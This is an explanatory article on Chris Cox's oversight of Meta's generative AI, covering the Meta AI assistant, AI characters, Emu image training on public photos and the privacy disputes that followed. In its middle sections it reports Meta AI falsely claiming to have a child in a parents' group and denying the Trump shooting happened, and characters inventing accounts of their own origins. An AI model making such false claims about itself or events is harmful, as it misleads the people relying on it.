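# Chris Cox on Meta's AI assistant, AI characters and image generators

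## Who is Chris Cox, and which AI products did he oversee?

Chris Cox is the chief product officer of Meta, the company that owns Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. From early 2023 to mid-2025 he also oversaw the company's generative AI, software that produces new text, images, speech or video on request. The best-known result is Meta AI, a general-purpose assistant inside Meta's apps. Meta also released AI characters, which are chatbots with a set name, personality and profile, and several tools that turn typed descriptions into pictures. Cox and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, were among the executives who presented these products to the public.

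Cox earned a bachelor's degree in symbolic systems, a programme that combines computer science with linguistics, philosophy and psychology, from Stanford in 2004. He joined Facebook in 2005 as its thirteenth software engineer. According to his official biography, Meta's *Chris Cox*, he helped build the first versions of News Feed, became vice president of product in 2008 and rose to chief product officer in 2014. He left in March 2019, after Zuckerberg announced a shift toward encrypted messaging, and returned to the same job in June 2020.

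### Who reported to whom

On 27 February 2023, three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Zuckerberg announced in a post that Meta would bring generative AI staff from teams across the company into a single product group. Barinka (2023), in *Meta’s Mark Zuckerberg goes big in the chatbot wars*, reported that the group would start with dozens of employees under Ahmad Al-Dahle, a machine learning executive who would report directly to Cox. Barinka took this reporting line as a sign that Meta wanted to use the technology across all its products. In the same post, Zuckerberg also promised characters, which he called "AI personas that can help people in a variety of ways".

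Two years later, at a Morgan Stanley investor conference on 5 March 2025, Cox said that building out the generative AI team took "almost all of my time", according to the transcript in *Meta at Morgan Stanley Conference* (2025). The work he described ranged from AI infrastructure to the assistant. Meta planned to spend $60 billion to $65 billion that year, much of it on that infrastructure. It used the infrastructure to train Llama, its family of large language models (systems that learn from huge amounts of text to generate text), and built the assistant on Llama.

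Cox split the group in two on 27 May 2025, in a memo disclosed by Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025). Connor Hayes took charge of an AI products team responsible for the Meta AI assistant, the AI features in Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and AI Studio, which lets users make and share their own characters. Al-Dahle and Amir Frenkel took charge of AGI Foundations, which handled Llama and the work on reasoning, multimedia and voice. Meta's older research lab, FAIR, stayed separate from both.

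That arrangement lasted just under five weeks. On 30 June Zuckerberg created Meta Superintelligence Labs and put Alexandr Wang, the former head of the data-labelling company Scale AI, in charge of it as Meta's first chief AI officer. In a memo quoted in *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org* (Goldman, 2025), Zuckerberg wrote that the new organisation included "all of our foundations, product, and FAIR teams". Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, became head of AI products and applied research. Both halves of what Cox had just reorganised appear to have gone to Wang and Friedman.

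A second memo, sent by Wang in August, removed most of the remaining doubt. It divided the lab into four groups and dissolved AGI Foundations, Digitimes reported. Al-Dahle, who had reported to Cox since the group's first day, now reported to Wang, as did Frenkel, according to Notebookcheck. In *Zuckerberg’s AI hires disrupt Meta with swift exits and threats to leave*, the Financial Times described a wider shift toward recent hires and away from veterans such as Cox, whom Zuckerberg had long relied on to run his favoured departments. Wang and Friedman still led the lab together in January 2026, when Mann and Huang updated their chart of its staff in *Meta Superintelligence Labs*.

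Meta's leadership changes in 2026 mostly involved people other than Cox. In July, Alex Schultz, who had run marketing and analytics, became the company's first chief data officer (Axios, *Meta names Alex Schultz first-ever chief data officer*, 2026). In September, Meta (2026) announced an Enterprise Platform to sell AI to businesses, led by Chirantan "CJ" Desai. Desai's appointment is related to an area Cox had singled out in March 2025, when he called AI agents that answer a business's customers in WhatsApp or Messenger the most obvious next place to look for revenue.

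It is unclear exactly what Cox runs now. Meta's biography of him lists Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger and Threads, along with the Generative AI, AI Research and Privacy organisations. The AI part of that list conflicts with the memo of June 2025. It also closely matches how Morgan Stanley's interviewer introduced Cox in March 2025, before the reorganisation, so it may be out of date. Cox probably runs the apps in which people use Meta's AI, while Wang's lab makes the AI. Muse, a personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026, fits this division. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reported that Muse runs on models developed under Wang, and Meta (2026) explained that people can message it in WhatsApp or in its own app.

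### What Meta launched, and when

Nearly all of the products people associate with Cox's period came out in the nineteen months between September 2023 and April 2025.

| Date | Launch | What it offered |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Meta AI, in beta | An assistant in WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram |
| September 2023 | 28 AI characters, in beta | Chatbots with their own interests and personalities, some with celebrity faces |
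| September 2023 | AI stickers | Stickers for chats, made from a typed description |
| December 2023 | Web image generator | Image generation on a website, outside the apps |
| 2024 | AI Studio for users | A way to make and share one's own character |
| 2024 | "Imagine me" | Generated images with the user in them |
| September 2024 | Voice for Meta AI | Spoken conversation with the assistant |
| April 2025 | Separate Meta AI app | The assistant on its own, with a public feed of exchanges that users had posted |

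Meta introduced the first three together at Connect, its annual conference. *Introducing New AI Experiences Across Our Family of Apps and Devices* (Meta, 2023) described an assistant that could look up real-time information and produce photorealistic images in seconds, at first only in the United States. The images came from Emu (Expressive Media Universe), a model Meta trained on public photos from Facebook and Instagram. VentureBeat reported that the real-time information came through a search partnership with Microsoft's Bing.

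Meta introduced AI Studio in September 2023, earlier than its place in the table suggests. Meta's own staff had used the platform to build the 28 characters, and the company planned from the start to open it to outsiders, including people who cannot write code, WiFi HiFi reported. Meta wanted businesses to use characters for customer service and creators to use them to extend their presence online.

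### How one model becomes an assistant and many characters

Meta introduced 29 chatbots to the public on one day. A company can build that many from a single language model by combining it with different text and software for each chatbot, which is the usual method across the industry.

In the first stage of training, the model reads an enormous quantity of text and learns to predict the next word or piece of a word. At the end of this stage it can continue a recipe, a legal contract or a stream of abuse about equally well, and it has no particular character. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers and on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. Safety training works the same way but uses requests such as asking for help with a weapon, for which a refusal earns the higher score. All of this changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine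 its output. The weights stay fixed after training, and every chatbot built on the model shares them.

The personality comes from a page or so of ordinary writing. Before the user's first message the software inserts a set of instructions, which the user normally does not see. For an assistant these might ask for short, accurate, neutral answers. For a character they give a name, a history, a way of talking, favourite subjects and some subjects to avoid. The model then estimates the next word given everything in front of it, instructions included, adds that word to the text, and repeats the process until the reply is complete. Suppose a user types "I open the door". After an assistant's instructions, the most probable reply is a polite question about which door the user means. After the instructions for the host of a fantasy game, it is a description of a torchlit corridor. The weights are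 identical in both cases and only the preceding text differs. (This is also why people with no technical training can make a character: the main thing they have to supply is the description.)

Instructions of this kind are weaker than they look because they are just more text for the model to take into account. As a chat grows longer, they make up a smaller share of that text, so a character can drift out of its role. They can also work against the safety training, since a persona written as a flirt or a villain makes flirtatious or menacing replies more likely. Developers therefore add filters, which are separate programs that check the user's messages and the model's replies and can block either. Filters, safety training and written rules are all called guardrails.

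A model's knowledge stops at the date of its training data, so to answer a question about last night's match, the system sends a query to a search engine, adds the results to the model's input, and has the model write an answer from them. It sends requests for pictures to an image model such as Emu. In *Meta at Morgan Stanley Conference*, Cox said that voice worked by converting speech to text, running the text through the language model, and converting the reply back to speech. He said that Llama 4, which was still in training, would take in and produce speech directly.

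A character that uses the same weights as the assistant has no more knowledge, but it spares the user the work of writing instructions and offers a particular persona to come back to. In his Connect keynote, quoted by Tech Brew (2023), Zuckerberg argued that people would want "a bunch of different AIs" for different purposes, whereas Meta's rivals were building one assistant for everything. On stage he played a Dungeons & Dragons-style game with a character that had Snoop Dogg's face. Fortune (2023) reported that users would summon a character in a chat and type to it, and it would reply in text while the face laughed or rolled its eyes.

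The characters also had Facebook and Instagram profiles that people could follow. Meta ran the profiles and explained that the celebrities were "representing the characters, not themselves" (Meta, 2023). This subtle distinction is hard to keep in mind when the chat shows a famous face, and it depends on users having read the explanation.

### How many people used them

In March 2025 Cox told the Morgan Stanley audience that Meta AI had 700 million monthly users, more than any other AI assistant. People could use it in Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, but not in Threads, and they most commonly reached it through WhatsApp. He named India, Mexico and Indonesia as countries where people are likely to be most comfortable talking to an assistant in a WhatsApp chat.

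Cox did not define "monthly user". In the industry, the term usually means a distinct account that takes some qualifying action at least once in a month, so someone who asks one question counts the same as someone who asks a hundred. Users of a separate app at least had to install and open it, but Meta AI sat inside apps that people had already opened for other reasons, so a stray tap might be enough to count. The total therefore depends heavily on which actions qualify. Cox mentioned that Meta AI had begun to summarise search results in Facebook and Instagram. If reading such a summary counts as use, the total includes people who never meant to consult an assistant.

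A single occasion can also raise the number of monthly users. Cox said Meta's staff had noticed a huge jump in Indian use of Meta AI around Valentine's Day, and found that people were using "Imagine me" to put themselves into greeting cards for friends. He said the habit continued afterwards, but anyone who used Meta AI only to make one card that February would still be a monthly user by the ordinary definition.

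In the same interview, Cox described a stricter test while discussing Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses. He said "the ultimate measure" of whether a product matters to someone is whether they still use it on a given day four months after buying it. He said the glasses did very well on that test, but gave no comparable result for Meta AI. The 700 million figure is best read as the number of accounts that used the assistant at least once in a month, an unknown number of them habitually.

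As of late 2026, the assistant is still running, and its app and website use Muse Spark, a closed model from Wang's lab, LatestLY reported. In October, Meta extended parental supervision to the app, according to Hutchinson's *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (2026). The Muse agent, which can send emails and book travel, is open only to adults in the United States, according to Ortutay's launch report, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026). In August, the website menu above Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) still listed AI Studio among the company's services. But in July Meta had withdrawn an Instagram tool that generated images from other people's public accounts, according to Miller's *Meta shuts down AI tool after backlash over public Instagram accounts* (2026).

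## What did Cox say the assistant and characters were for, and which limits did he admit?

In 2023 Cox talked about group chats, chatbots with personalities and tools for businesses, but by March 2025 he was describing a single assistant that would get to know a person over years. The problems he acknowledged were mostly about how useful the assistant was and how soon it would improve. He said little about harm.

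### Group chats, personalities and voice

On 17 October 2023, about three weeks after Meta launched the assistant and the 28 characters, Cox spoke at WSJ Tech Live, a conference in Laguna Beach, California. *Tech Live 2023* (2023), a Wall Street Journal podcast episode about the talk, summed up Meta's plan as connecting users with chatbots as well as with friends. Cox's best-documented remarks there were about businesses. He said there was "a huge demand from business for better tools" and that making businesses more effective was among the most important near-term uses of AI, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Says Advertisers Want Better AI Chatbots*.

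Three days later the Wall Street Journal published an interview with him, *Q&A with Chris Cox on Meta's plans to incorporate generative AI* (2023). According to the summary that circulated on news aggregators, he discussed how AI could improve group chats and why Meta was making chatbots with personalities, such as a dungeon master played by Snoop Dogg. The summary doesn't include his answers.

When Meta launched the assistant, it gave its own example of help in a group chat. Friends are discussing which trail to hike near Santa Cruz, and the assistant lists options in the chat so they can choose together. This has a small advantage over a search engine, since nobody has to leave the conversation and everyone sees the same answer. The case for personalities is harder to reconstruct, and the closest argument on record is Zuckerberg's, that people would want different AIs for different purposes.

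Meta had retired the celebrity characters by the time Cox appeared on television on 25 September 2024. In CNBC's *Meta's Chief Product Officer Chris Cox talks new AR glasses* (2024), he called voice for Meta AI the day's "big announcement" for consumers. He said the assistant spoke with a natural melody and responded with very little delay, so people in the United States could now have an ordinary conversation with it.

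### An assistant that knows the user

Cox made his fullest case to investors at the Morgan Stanley conference on 5 March 2025. According to *Meta at Morgan Stanley Conference*, he wanted a freely available assistant that understood a person's interests, reading level and preferred sources, and could keep up a conversation "over the span of years". He contrasted this with the "single shot one player experiences" that people had at the time.

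Such an assistant needs a memory, which a language model with fixed weights does not have by itself. Software has to save facts about the user, such as a sore knee or a race in October, and supply the relevant ones when the user asks a new question. So the assistant can get better at advising a particular runner only if Meta keeps information about that runner. Engadget's *LlamaCon 2025 live* (2025) noted that in the separate app Meta released that April, the assistant could already draw on American and Canadian users' profiles and the posts they had liked.

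Cox described two main uses. The first, which he called "search two point zero", was asking about something already on the screen, such as a news story, the Oscars or a meme the user is embarrassed not to understand. The second was a long-running conversation about a personal interest. Cox runs marathons and plays the piano, and he said an assistant could learn how to talk to him about his progress in a way a one-off search could not.

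Cox's main example was how his ten-year-old son used the assistant. On the drive to school, Cox would turn on voice mode and let the boy ask about anything, starting with the day's news and how Congress normally works. But the boy's eyes "really lit up" when the subject changed to Dungeons & Dragons. He told the assistant he was a level four druid, and it asked which subclass he had chosen. Cox joked that 99% of humans would have had no idea what the boy was talking about.

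The question was sensible, since a druid has chosen a subclass by level four under the game's rules. The story is good evidence that the assistant could keep up a conversation with a child about a niche subject. It is weaker evidence for the larger idea, because everything in it could happen in one car ride with no memory of earlier chats. Cox presented it as an early example of what better voice and personalisation would allow.

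At Meta's Connect conference in September 2025, Cox extended the idea from the assistant to the apps, telling TBPN (2025), a live technology talk show, that everything in Facebook and Instagram should respond to a person's interests and values. He added that Meta was "a pretty long way away" from this, and that he still saw posts about things he had lost interest in weeks before.

### Usefulness first, and uses that people find for themselves

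Morgan Stanley's interviewer asked whether Meta AI, if it knew that Cox was a runner, could offer to sell him shoes. Cox replied that Meta would first work out the right way to have an ongoing conversation with someone, at the right time, and only then how to make money from it. Making money from people's chats with the assistant was "not a priority right now". Businesses came first, much as they had at Tech Live. He said about four million advertisers were using Meta's generative tools to make images or text, and Meta was already testing its agents for answering customers.

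Asked about the most underappreciated opportunity in AI, Cox said he thought generative AI was an extraordinary technology that "no one knows how to use", and that people would learn from others like themselves. A paralegal who wants to know what a chatbot is good for should ask other paralegals. He compared this to the early years of Facebook, when the company watched how older people, high school students and people in Colombia came to use the site.

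Cox's evidence was the Indian Valentine's cards. Meta had already promoted and explained "Imagine me", to a polite reception, before people in India found a reason to use it and passed the idea around. Cox is the only source for the story and gave no figures, so it is hard to know how much use grew or how much of the growth lasted. Still, it is plausible that the idea spread this way, which would explain why Meta's own instructions had done so little. But a company that learns what its product is for by watching people use it will often learn about misuses the same way, after release.

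Eight weeks later, at Meta's LlamaCon developer conference, Cox said that many people did not know what to do with Meta AI or what it could do. According to Engadget, he gave this as the reason for the Discover feed, where users could see what others had asked. Zuckerberg claimed that same morning that the assistant had almost a billion monthly users.

### The limits he admitted

Some of Cox's admissions at Morgan Stanley came in passing. One was that an assistant that brings up subjects unasked could irritate people. (The automatic transcript has him say that the hard problem is "how to have it be annoying", which is evidently missing a "not".)

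Cox admitted the other limits at the end, when the interviewer asked which challenge people were overlooking. He chose patience. He had been part of Stanford's AI lab in 2005, when its self-driving car won a desert race organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Everyone said then, and for years afterwards, that self-driving cars were three to five years away. He concluded that hype runs ahead of technology and that "edge cases", the rare situations that a designer did not plan for, are "crazy hard". He also expected the "deeply human" parts of intelligence to take much longer than doing well in mathematics.

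These warnings about timing are reasonable. But when Cox was asked about overlooked challenges, he didn't mention false answers, privacy or people growing attached to a chatbot. Safety came up once in the interview, as one of several reasons researchers like to work on openly released models. This was probably partly because the audience was investors, who mainly wanted to know when the spending would pay off.

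TBPN's hosts came closer to the subject of reliability in September, when they asked how Cox judged the quality of a product whose output varies from one use to the next, unlike a button that either works or doesn't. He answered that AI makes it much easier to detect edge cases. That may well be true of software testing, but his answer leaves out how Meta decides whether an assistant's answers are good enough to release.

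### What happened to the characters

Two weeks before Cox's Tech Live appearance, Sternlicht (2023), in *Meta’s AI characters played by celebrities like Charli D’Amelio and Tom Brady*, tested several of the celebrity characters ahead of their general release and found that they ignored or insulted the stars' businesses. D'Amelio, a TikTok star, had a sponsorship deal with Dunkin, but Coco, the character with her face, said it didn't "really do dunkin" because coffee made it jittery. Coco also preferred Lululemon to the clothing brand D'Amelio had founded. Brady's character seemed not to know about his line of snacks.

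Meta's representative answered that the public should see the celebrities as actors, whose resemblance to the characters was limited and mostly physical. The comparison is only partly fair, because an actor can read a script in advance and refuse a line, while a language model writes the lines during the chat. If its instructions don't cover Dunkin, it will produce whatever suits a jittery young dancer. Adding the sponsors to the instructions would have created a different problem, because Meta would have been giving away advertising that it normally sells. The company said only that it had not designed the characters to mention paying advertisers.

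*The synthetic social network is coming*, published by the newsletter Platformer in launch week, doubted that the characters had more than "passing novelty value". It argued that anyone who wants to talk to a synthetic MrBeast, the YouTube star, presumably wants it to be MrBeast, but Meta was offering a big brother called Zach with MrBeast's face.

Meta shut down the celebrity chatbots in the summer of 2024, after about ten months. *RIP Meta's Celebrity AI Chatbots* (Siegler, 2024) quoted a report by The Information that none had gained a particularly large following. Meta had reportedly paid top creators as much as $5 million, according to Business Insider's *Meta scraps celebrity AI chatbots after less than a year* (2024). Meta's spokesperson Liz Sweeney said the company "took a lot of learnings" from the project and described AI Studio, which had just opened to American creators, as its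 next step, according to The Verge's *Meta moves on from its celebrity lookalike AI chatbots* (2024). Follower counts are an imperfect measure, since people could chat with a character without following it. But Meta offered no better number, and it is hard to believe it would have closed a popular product so soon.

Some of the less famous characters lasted a few months longer. Around New Year 2025, the Financial Times published an article about Meta's hopes for AI characters on its platforms, and users went looking for the existing ones. They found "Liv", whose profile described a Black queer mother of two, and "Grandpa Brian". GZERO Media's *Meta wants AI users but maybe not like this* recounted that Liv told a Washington Post columnist that none of its creators were Black. Brian told a CNN reporter that it came from interviews with retirees at a New York charity, but the charity did not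 exist.

Liv's answer, which many readers took as a confession, deserves the same suspicion as Brian's, because a language model has no information about the staff who wrote its instructions unless someone supplies it. Both answers may have been inventions that fitted the question.

Meta began removing the profiles within hours. According to Ammon News' *Meta is killing off its own AI-powered Instagram and Facebook profiles*, Sweeney said that the profiles came from an early experiment launched in 2023, that humans had managed them, and that Meta was taking them down to fix a bug that stopped people from blocking them. The bug was real, but fixing it would not have stopped the chatbots from giving reporters false accounts of their own origins.

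### False answers from the assistant

The assistant had invented facts too. In April 2024 the Associated Press reported that Meta AI had joined a discussion in a private Facebook group for Manhattan mothers and claimed to have a child in the city's schools. When members challenged it, the assistant apologised and said it was only a language model. Meta said the technology was new and might not always give the intended response, as with all generative AI systems.

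The mistake probably arose because most replies to a parent's question about schools in such a group begin with the writer's own child, and a model trained on human writing tends to produce similar replies. Meta's software made matters worse by letting the assistant answer a group post on its own if someone had asked a question and no one had replied within an hour. Cox's later worry about an assistant speaking up at the wrong moment was therefore well founded, but the assistant's false claims to the mothers were a more serious problem than the annoyance of an uninvited reply.

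A more serious case followed the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump on 13 July 2024. Meta at first had the assistant decline questions about the shooting. After Meta lifted that restriction, the assistant told some users that the attack had never happened. Joel Kaplan, then Meta's head of global public policy, wrote on 30 July that this had happened in a small number of cases and that Meta was working to fix it. He attributed it to hallucination, the industry's term for fluent but false statements by a model, and said every generative AI system had the problem.

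Kaplan was right about the industry, and two incidents are weak evidence of how often the assistant was wrong. But eight months later Cox recommended the assistant for news, among other uses, and his son's questions about Congress were broadly similar. A user who asks about an unfamiliar event will have trouble noticing a false answer.

### Was Meta at the frontier?

Cox told investors in March 2025 that Meta had built one of the industry's leading generative AI teams and had released Llama 3 "at the frontier" the previous April. He said its successor, Llama 4, would be able to use tools such as a web browser and to reason, which means working through a problem in writing before answering. NBC Washington's *Meta product chief says Llama 4 will power AI agents* also reported these plans. Meta released the first Llama 4 models in early April. At LlamaCon later that month, Engadget observed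 that the company still had no reasoning model and that Zuckerberg kept avoiding the subject.

In July 2026, Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, explained to Kantrowitz (2026), in *Meta’s Path To AI Relevance, According To Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth*, that Meta had used up all its longer-term research ideas on Llama 3 and "unwittingly killed the pipeline". When it came to build Llama 4, the company was behind on reasoning and on mixture of experts, a design that saves computation by using only part of the model for each piece of text. This was a marked change from October 2023, when Bosworth rejected the suggestion that Meta was lagging, in AFP's *Meta technology chief defends tech titan's AI strategy* (2023).

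Bosworth's account casts doubt on Cox's description of Meta's position, but Cox may still have believed it. Llama 3 was well received, and Bosworth said Meta's leaders did not realise at the time how it had hurt them. Cox had also acknowledged that Meta, like others, was still learning to use mixture of experts well.

Cox and Bosworth largely agree about the product. Like Cox, Bosworth blamed a hype cycle for the slow spread of consumer AI, which he called "too fussy" for daily life. He had built an agent for himself and his wife in a WhatsApp chat, but she never used it. He also said that Meta AI would "ideally already know" that a user was training for a race. Cox had used almost the same example sixteen months earlier, and the feature was still at the planning stage when Bosworth spoke.

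### From conversations to advertising

Cox's assurance about revenue held for about seven months. On 1 October 2025 Meta announced that from 16 December it would use what people typed or said to its AI products to choose the posts and ads they saw. In its example, someone who chats with Meta AI about hiking might later see an ad for boots. The change did not initially apply in the European Union, Britain or South Korea. Elsewhere, people could opt out only by not using the AI.

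In a September 2023 letter to Meta, Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts warned that chatbots could help companies aim advertising at an "audience of one" (Markey, 2023). Meta began its reply by saying it took pride in introducing new technology in a "responsible, safe, and thoughtful way" (Meta, 2023). Axios returned to the issue in *Meta wants its bots to be your friends* (2025), when the separate app came out, and asked whose interests a chatbot serves when it knows the details of a person's life and its owner profits from their attention.

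Meta defended the 2025 change as a way to make recommendations more relevant, and said it would not use conversations about religion, health, politics, sexual orientation and several other sensitive subjects to target ads. The policy is technically compatible with what Cox had told investors, since he had said "right now" and Meta was using the chats to sell ads elsewhere in its apps rather than putting ads in the chats. But few people who heard him say that usefulness came first would have expected the change within the year.

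There is no public evidence of Cox's part in the decision. Wang's lab had taken over the AI teams by then, but Cox's responsibility for privacy still bore directly on the decision. Two weeks before the announcement, he told TBPN that he also led Meta's privacy team, which he called "the team that thinks about protecting user data".

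## What did Cox say about using people's photos, and how did the image tools and the Discover feed fare?

Meta was using its users' material to build AI products long before it began using their chats to choose ads. In May 2024 Cox spoke openly about training Emu on public photos, and said that transparency mattered most in using such data, followed by control. Meta's image tools and its Discover feed can both be judged on transparency and control.

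### How Meta made Emu

Emu is a diffusion model. In training, software adds random noise to a photograph and the model learns to remove it, using the photo's caption as a guide. After training, the model can start from pure noise and a typed description, and remove the noise step by step to produce a new image. To save computation, Emu does this on a compressed version of the image, which a separate network then expands to full size.

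Dai, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Emu*, described training an image model in two stages. They first trained it on 1.1 billion images paired with text, after which it could draw almost anything, though often not very attractively. They then trained it briefly on just 2,000 exceptionally good photographs, a stage they named quality-tuning. They hypothesized that the model could already make beautiful pictures and only needed steering toward them.

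Finding those 2,000 images took far more work than training on them. Meta started with billions of images and used software to discard offensive pictures, pictures covered in text and pictures that didn't match their captions. Further filters, including one based on the number of likes, cut the pool to 200,000. Trained annotators reduced it to 20,000, and specialists in photography chose the final set by judging composition, lighting, colour and whether each picture was among the best they had ever seen of its subject. The researchers then wrote a new caption for each picture.

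The researchers compared the quality-tuned Emu with SDXL, a leading freely available image model at the time, and with Emu before quality-tuning. They showed people pairs of images made from the same prompt and asked which they preferred. They used 1,600 prompts from PartiPrompts, a standard test, and 2,100 of their own, based on what real users type.

| Comparison | Prompts | Preferred Emu | Preferred the rival |
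|---|---|---|---|
| Looks, against Emu before tuning | PartiPrompts | 82.9% | 15.4% |
| Looks, against Emu before tuning | Meta's own | 91.2% | 7.9% |
| Match to the prompt, against Emu before tuning | PartiPrompts | 36.7% | 21.0% |
| Match to the prompt, against Emu before tuning | Meta's own | 47.9% | 18.5% |
| Looks, against SDXL | PartiPrompts | 68.4% | 29.5% |
| Looks, against SDXL | Meta's own | 71.3% | 27.5% |

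Even 100 photographs raised Emu's win rate against SDXL from 24.8% to 60.3%. These results were strong for 2023, but they mostly measure how good the images look. The people judging looks never saw the prompt, so an attractive image of the wrong thing could win. The people judging whether the images matched the prompt did see it, but they recorded a tie if neither image fitted. The figures therefore don't show how often Emu drew what someone had asked for.

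Dai and colleagues didn't name the source of the images either. They mentioned only a "large internal pre-training dataset", although a filter based on likes suggests that the images came from a social network. According to Tangermann's *Meta’s New Image-Generating AI Is Trained on Your Instagram and Facebook Posts*, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told Reuters that the company used posts from Facebook and Instagram but left out private ones. So people had to learn from executives' interviews whether their photos might have been used to train Emu.

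### What Cox said at Bloomberg's summit

Sarah Frier and Tom Giles of Bloomberg interviewed Cox on stage in San Francisco on 9 May 2024. According to the machine-made transcript in *Meta’s Cox on Building AI Into the Product Suite* (2024), they asked about the advantage Meta's user content gave it while competitors were hunting for good data. Cox answered that the advantage was "really the public images" on Facebook and Instagram, along with public text. He credited much of Emu's quality to Instagram, which he called "one of the great repositories of incredible imagery".

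This fits the Emu paper. Two thousand photographs were mainly responsible for making Emu's pictures attractive, but a company can only be that selective if it has billions to choose from.

"We don't train on private stuff," Cox said in the interview, nor on what people share with their friends, but "we do train on things that are public". This is his best-known statement from the interview, but it is missing from the transcript. PetaPixel's *Meta is Using Your Instagram Photos to Train its ‘Amazing’ AI* (2024) quoted it and reproduced a post from Bloomberg's events account that also quoted it, so there is little reason to doubt that he said it.

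The interviewers then asked whether regulators were right to look into training on users' content, and Cox named transparency and control in his answer. He conceded that "increasingly there's not a lot of transparency" and said this was something "we all need to improve". He made this admission on behalf of the whole industry, though, and said that Meta had been publishing where it stood.

Cox's example of control was that Meta honours "no AI" tags and robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner lists the pages that automated programs should leave alone. If publishers signal that they don't want their data in training, Cox said, Meta doesn't use it. He described these signals as guardrails for "institutions", and they mostly help those that can edit the file on their own sites, such as newspapers. A photographer can't edit Instagram's robots.txt, so blocking AI programs from a personal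 website does little to protect pictures that are also posted publicly on Instagram.

### Does "public" mean yes?

Photographers immediately objected that they couldn't practically keep their accounts private because, as PetaPixel pointed out, they need public ones to get their work and names known. Isabelle Doran of Britain's Association of Photographers told the site that image generators were "actively competing with professional photographers". She asked companies to disclose which copyrighted pictures they had used, to get permission and to pay.

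At an Australian parliamentary inquiry in September 2024, Senator David Shoebridge put it to Melinda Claybaugh, Meta's global privacy director, that Meta had taken every public post since 2007 unless the user had deliberately made it private. "Correct," she answered, according to a report republished by techyes. Someone who posted a portrait in 2012 was deciding who could look at it, and could hardly have been deciding whether to help train a competitor that didn't exist yet. Meta could reply that photographers accepted Instagram's terms in return for years of free publicity, but that is a reasonable description only of the bargain as it stood when most of them joined.

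Popular Science's *Angry Instagram posts won’t stop Meta AI from using your content* reported that more than 130,000 users had tried to refuse anyway by resharing an objection on Instagram, which had no effect. Creative Bloq's *Artists threaten to leave Instagram in droves over AI art training* reported that some artists moved to Cara, a rival app.

Only the account holder chooses to make an account public, but many photos also show other people. Meta faced this problem in July 2026 with Muse Image, a newer model from Alexandr Wang's lab. It let users tag any adult's public Instagram account and put that person into a generated picture. Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026) reported that the person received no notice and had to opt out in advance. The talent agency CAA demanded documented consent, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA advised all Instagram users to opt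 out.

Meta dropped the feature three days after launch. It said it had meant "to give people control over whether their public content could be referenced", Bueno Rebolledo and Dey reported in *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash*. Meta has continued to train on public photos, which relies on much the same reading of "public". The difference may mostly be that people can recognise their own faces in a generated picture but can't see how one photograph changed a model's weights.

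### Who could object, and what the courts decided

Under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, a company needs a legal basis to process personal data. Meta relies on "legitimate interest" rather than consent. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) explained that the interest here is Meta's economic interest in developing and marketing an AI product. Because Meta relies on this basis, Europeans have a legal right to object.

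In March 2024, Meta told Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises it for the EU, about its training plans. The regulator raised concerns, and Meta paused the plans that June. According to the commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025), Meta then made its objection form easier to use, gave people longer notice and added filters before 27 May 2025, when it started training on Europeans' public posts.

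Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) described the objection form's limits in *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025). Users don't have to give a reason, but an objection affects only future training, because nobody can yet remove a photo's influence from a finished model. It also doesn't cover pictures of the user on other people's accounts.

Cox's sentence about friends also didn't mention an exception for messages. Meta's objection page as of September 2025, quoted in Pesch's *AI hot mess*, promised not to train on private messages with friends and family "unless you or someone in the chat" shares them with its AI. One friend who asks the assistant about a message can therefore expose what another wrote to training. Cox's assurance may have been accurate in 2024, but by late 2025 it needed a qualification.

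The United States has no general federal privacy law with a comparable right, so an American's main option was to make their posts private. Working photographers who did that could no longer use those posts to advertise their work to the public.

In 2025, two German courts declined to stop the training. On 23 May, the Higher Regional Court in Cologne refused a consumer organisation's request for an emergency ban. It reasoned that the posts were already public, so using them posed little additional risk, and that Meta had reduced the remaining dangers by removing identifying details and letting people opt out, according to BDK Advokati's *German court takes pragmatic approach to GDPR*. The ruling was provisional, and a full trial could end differently, as The Decoder noted.

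Pesch, a law professor at Erlangen-Nürnberg, sharply criticised the Cologne decision. She argued that the judges relied too much on informal statements by a Meta manager and on the Irish regulator's press release, which came out the night before the hearing and cited no provision of the GDPR. Her account of the hearing comes partly from two people who attended, one of them from the losing side. But her complaint about the press release is easy to check, and it is fair because the statement lists Meta's improvements without arguing that the training is lawful.

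In August a court in Schleswig rejected a second application, from the Dutch consumer group SOMI, because it was not urgent enough. SOMI still maintained that the judgment showed a breach of the GDPR, according to MLex's *Meta AI training breached GDPR rules but German court rejects block* (2025). Neither case produced a final ruling on whether the training is legal.

New legislation hasn't settled the matter either. The European Commission proposed writing into the GDPR that companies may rely on legitimate interest to train AI. In May 2026, the Council, which represents national governments, was considering a compromise text that deleted the proposal, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). The law firm Noerr regretted that the proposal's substance survived only in a recital, a non-binding explanatory passage.

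In October 2026 Meta announced terms that went further, extending its rights to content from business accounts, including material on websites linked to those accounts (the Ukrainian outlet Texty, *Персональні дані для штучного інтелекту Meta*). Norwegian media companies went to court over Meta's plans to use their journalism (Euronews, *Norwegian media sue Meta over plans to use their journalism for AI*, 2026). They evidently doubted that the opt-out signals Cox had praised would protect them. Users in the EU and Britain could object to some of the new uses "for now" (Cole, *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object*, 2026), but Norway's data protection authority warned that it was almost impossible to be sure an objection had worked (Digi.no, *Meta trener KI på brukernes innlegg og bilder*, 2026). Meta put the terms on hold on or shortly before 5 November (Cole, *Everyone Everywhere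 Hated Meta’s New AI Training Terms. Now, They’re On Pause*, 2026).

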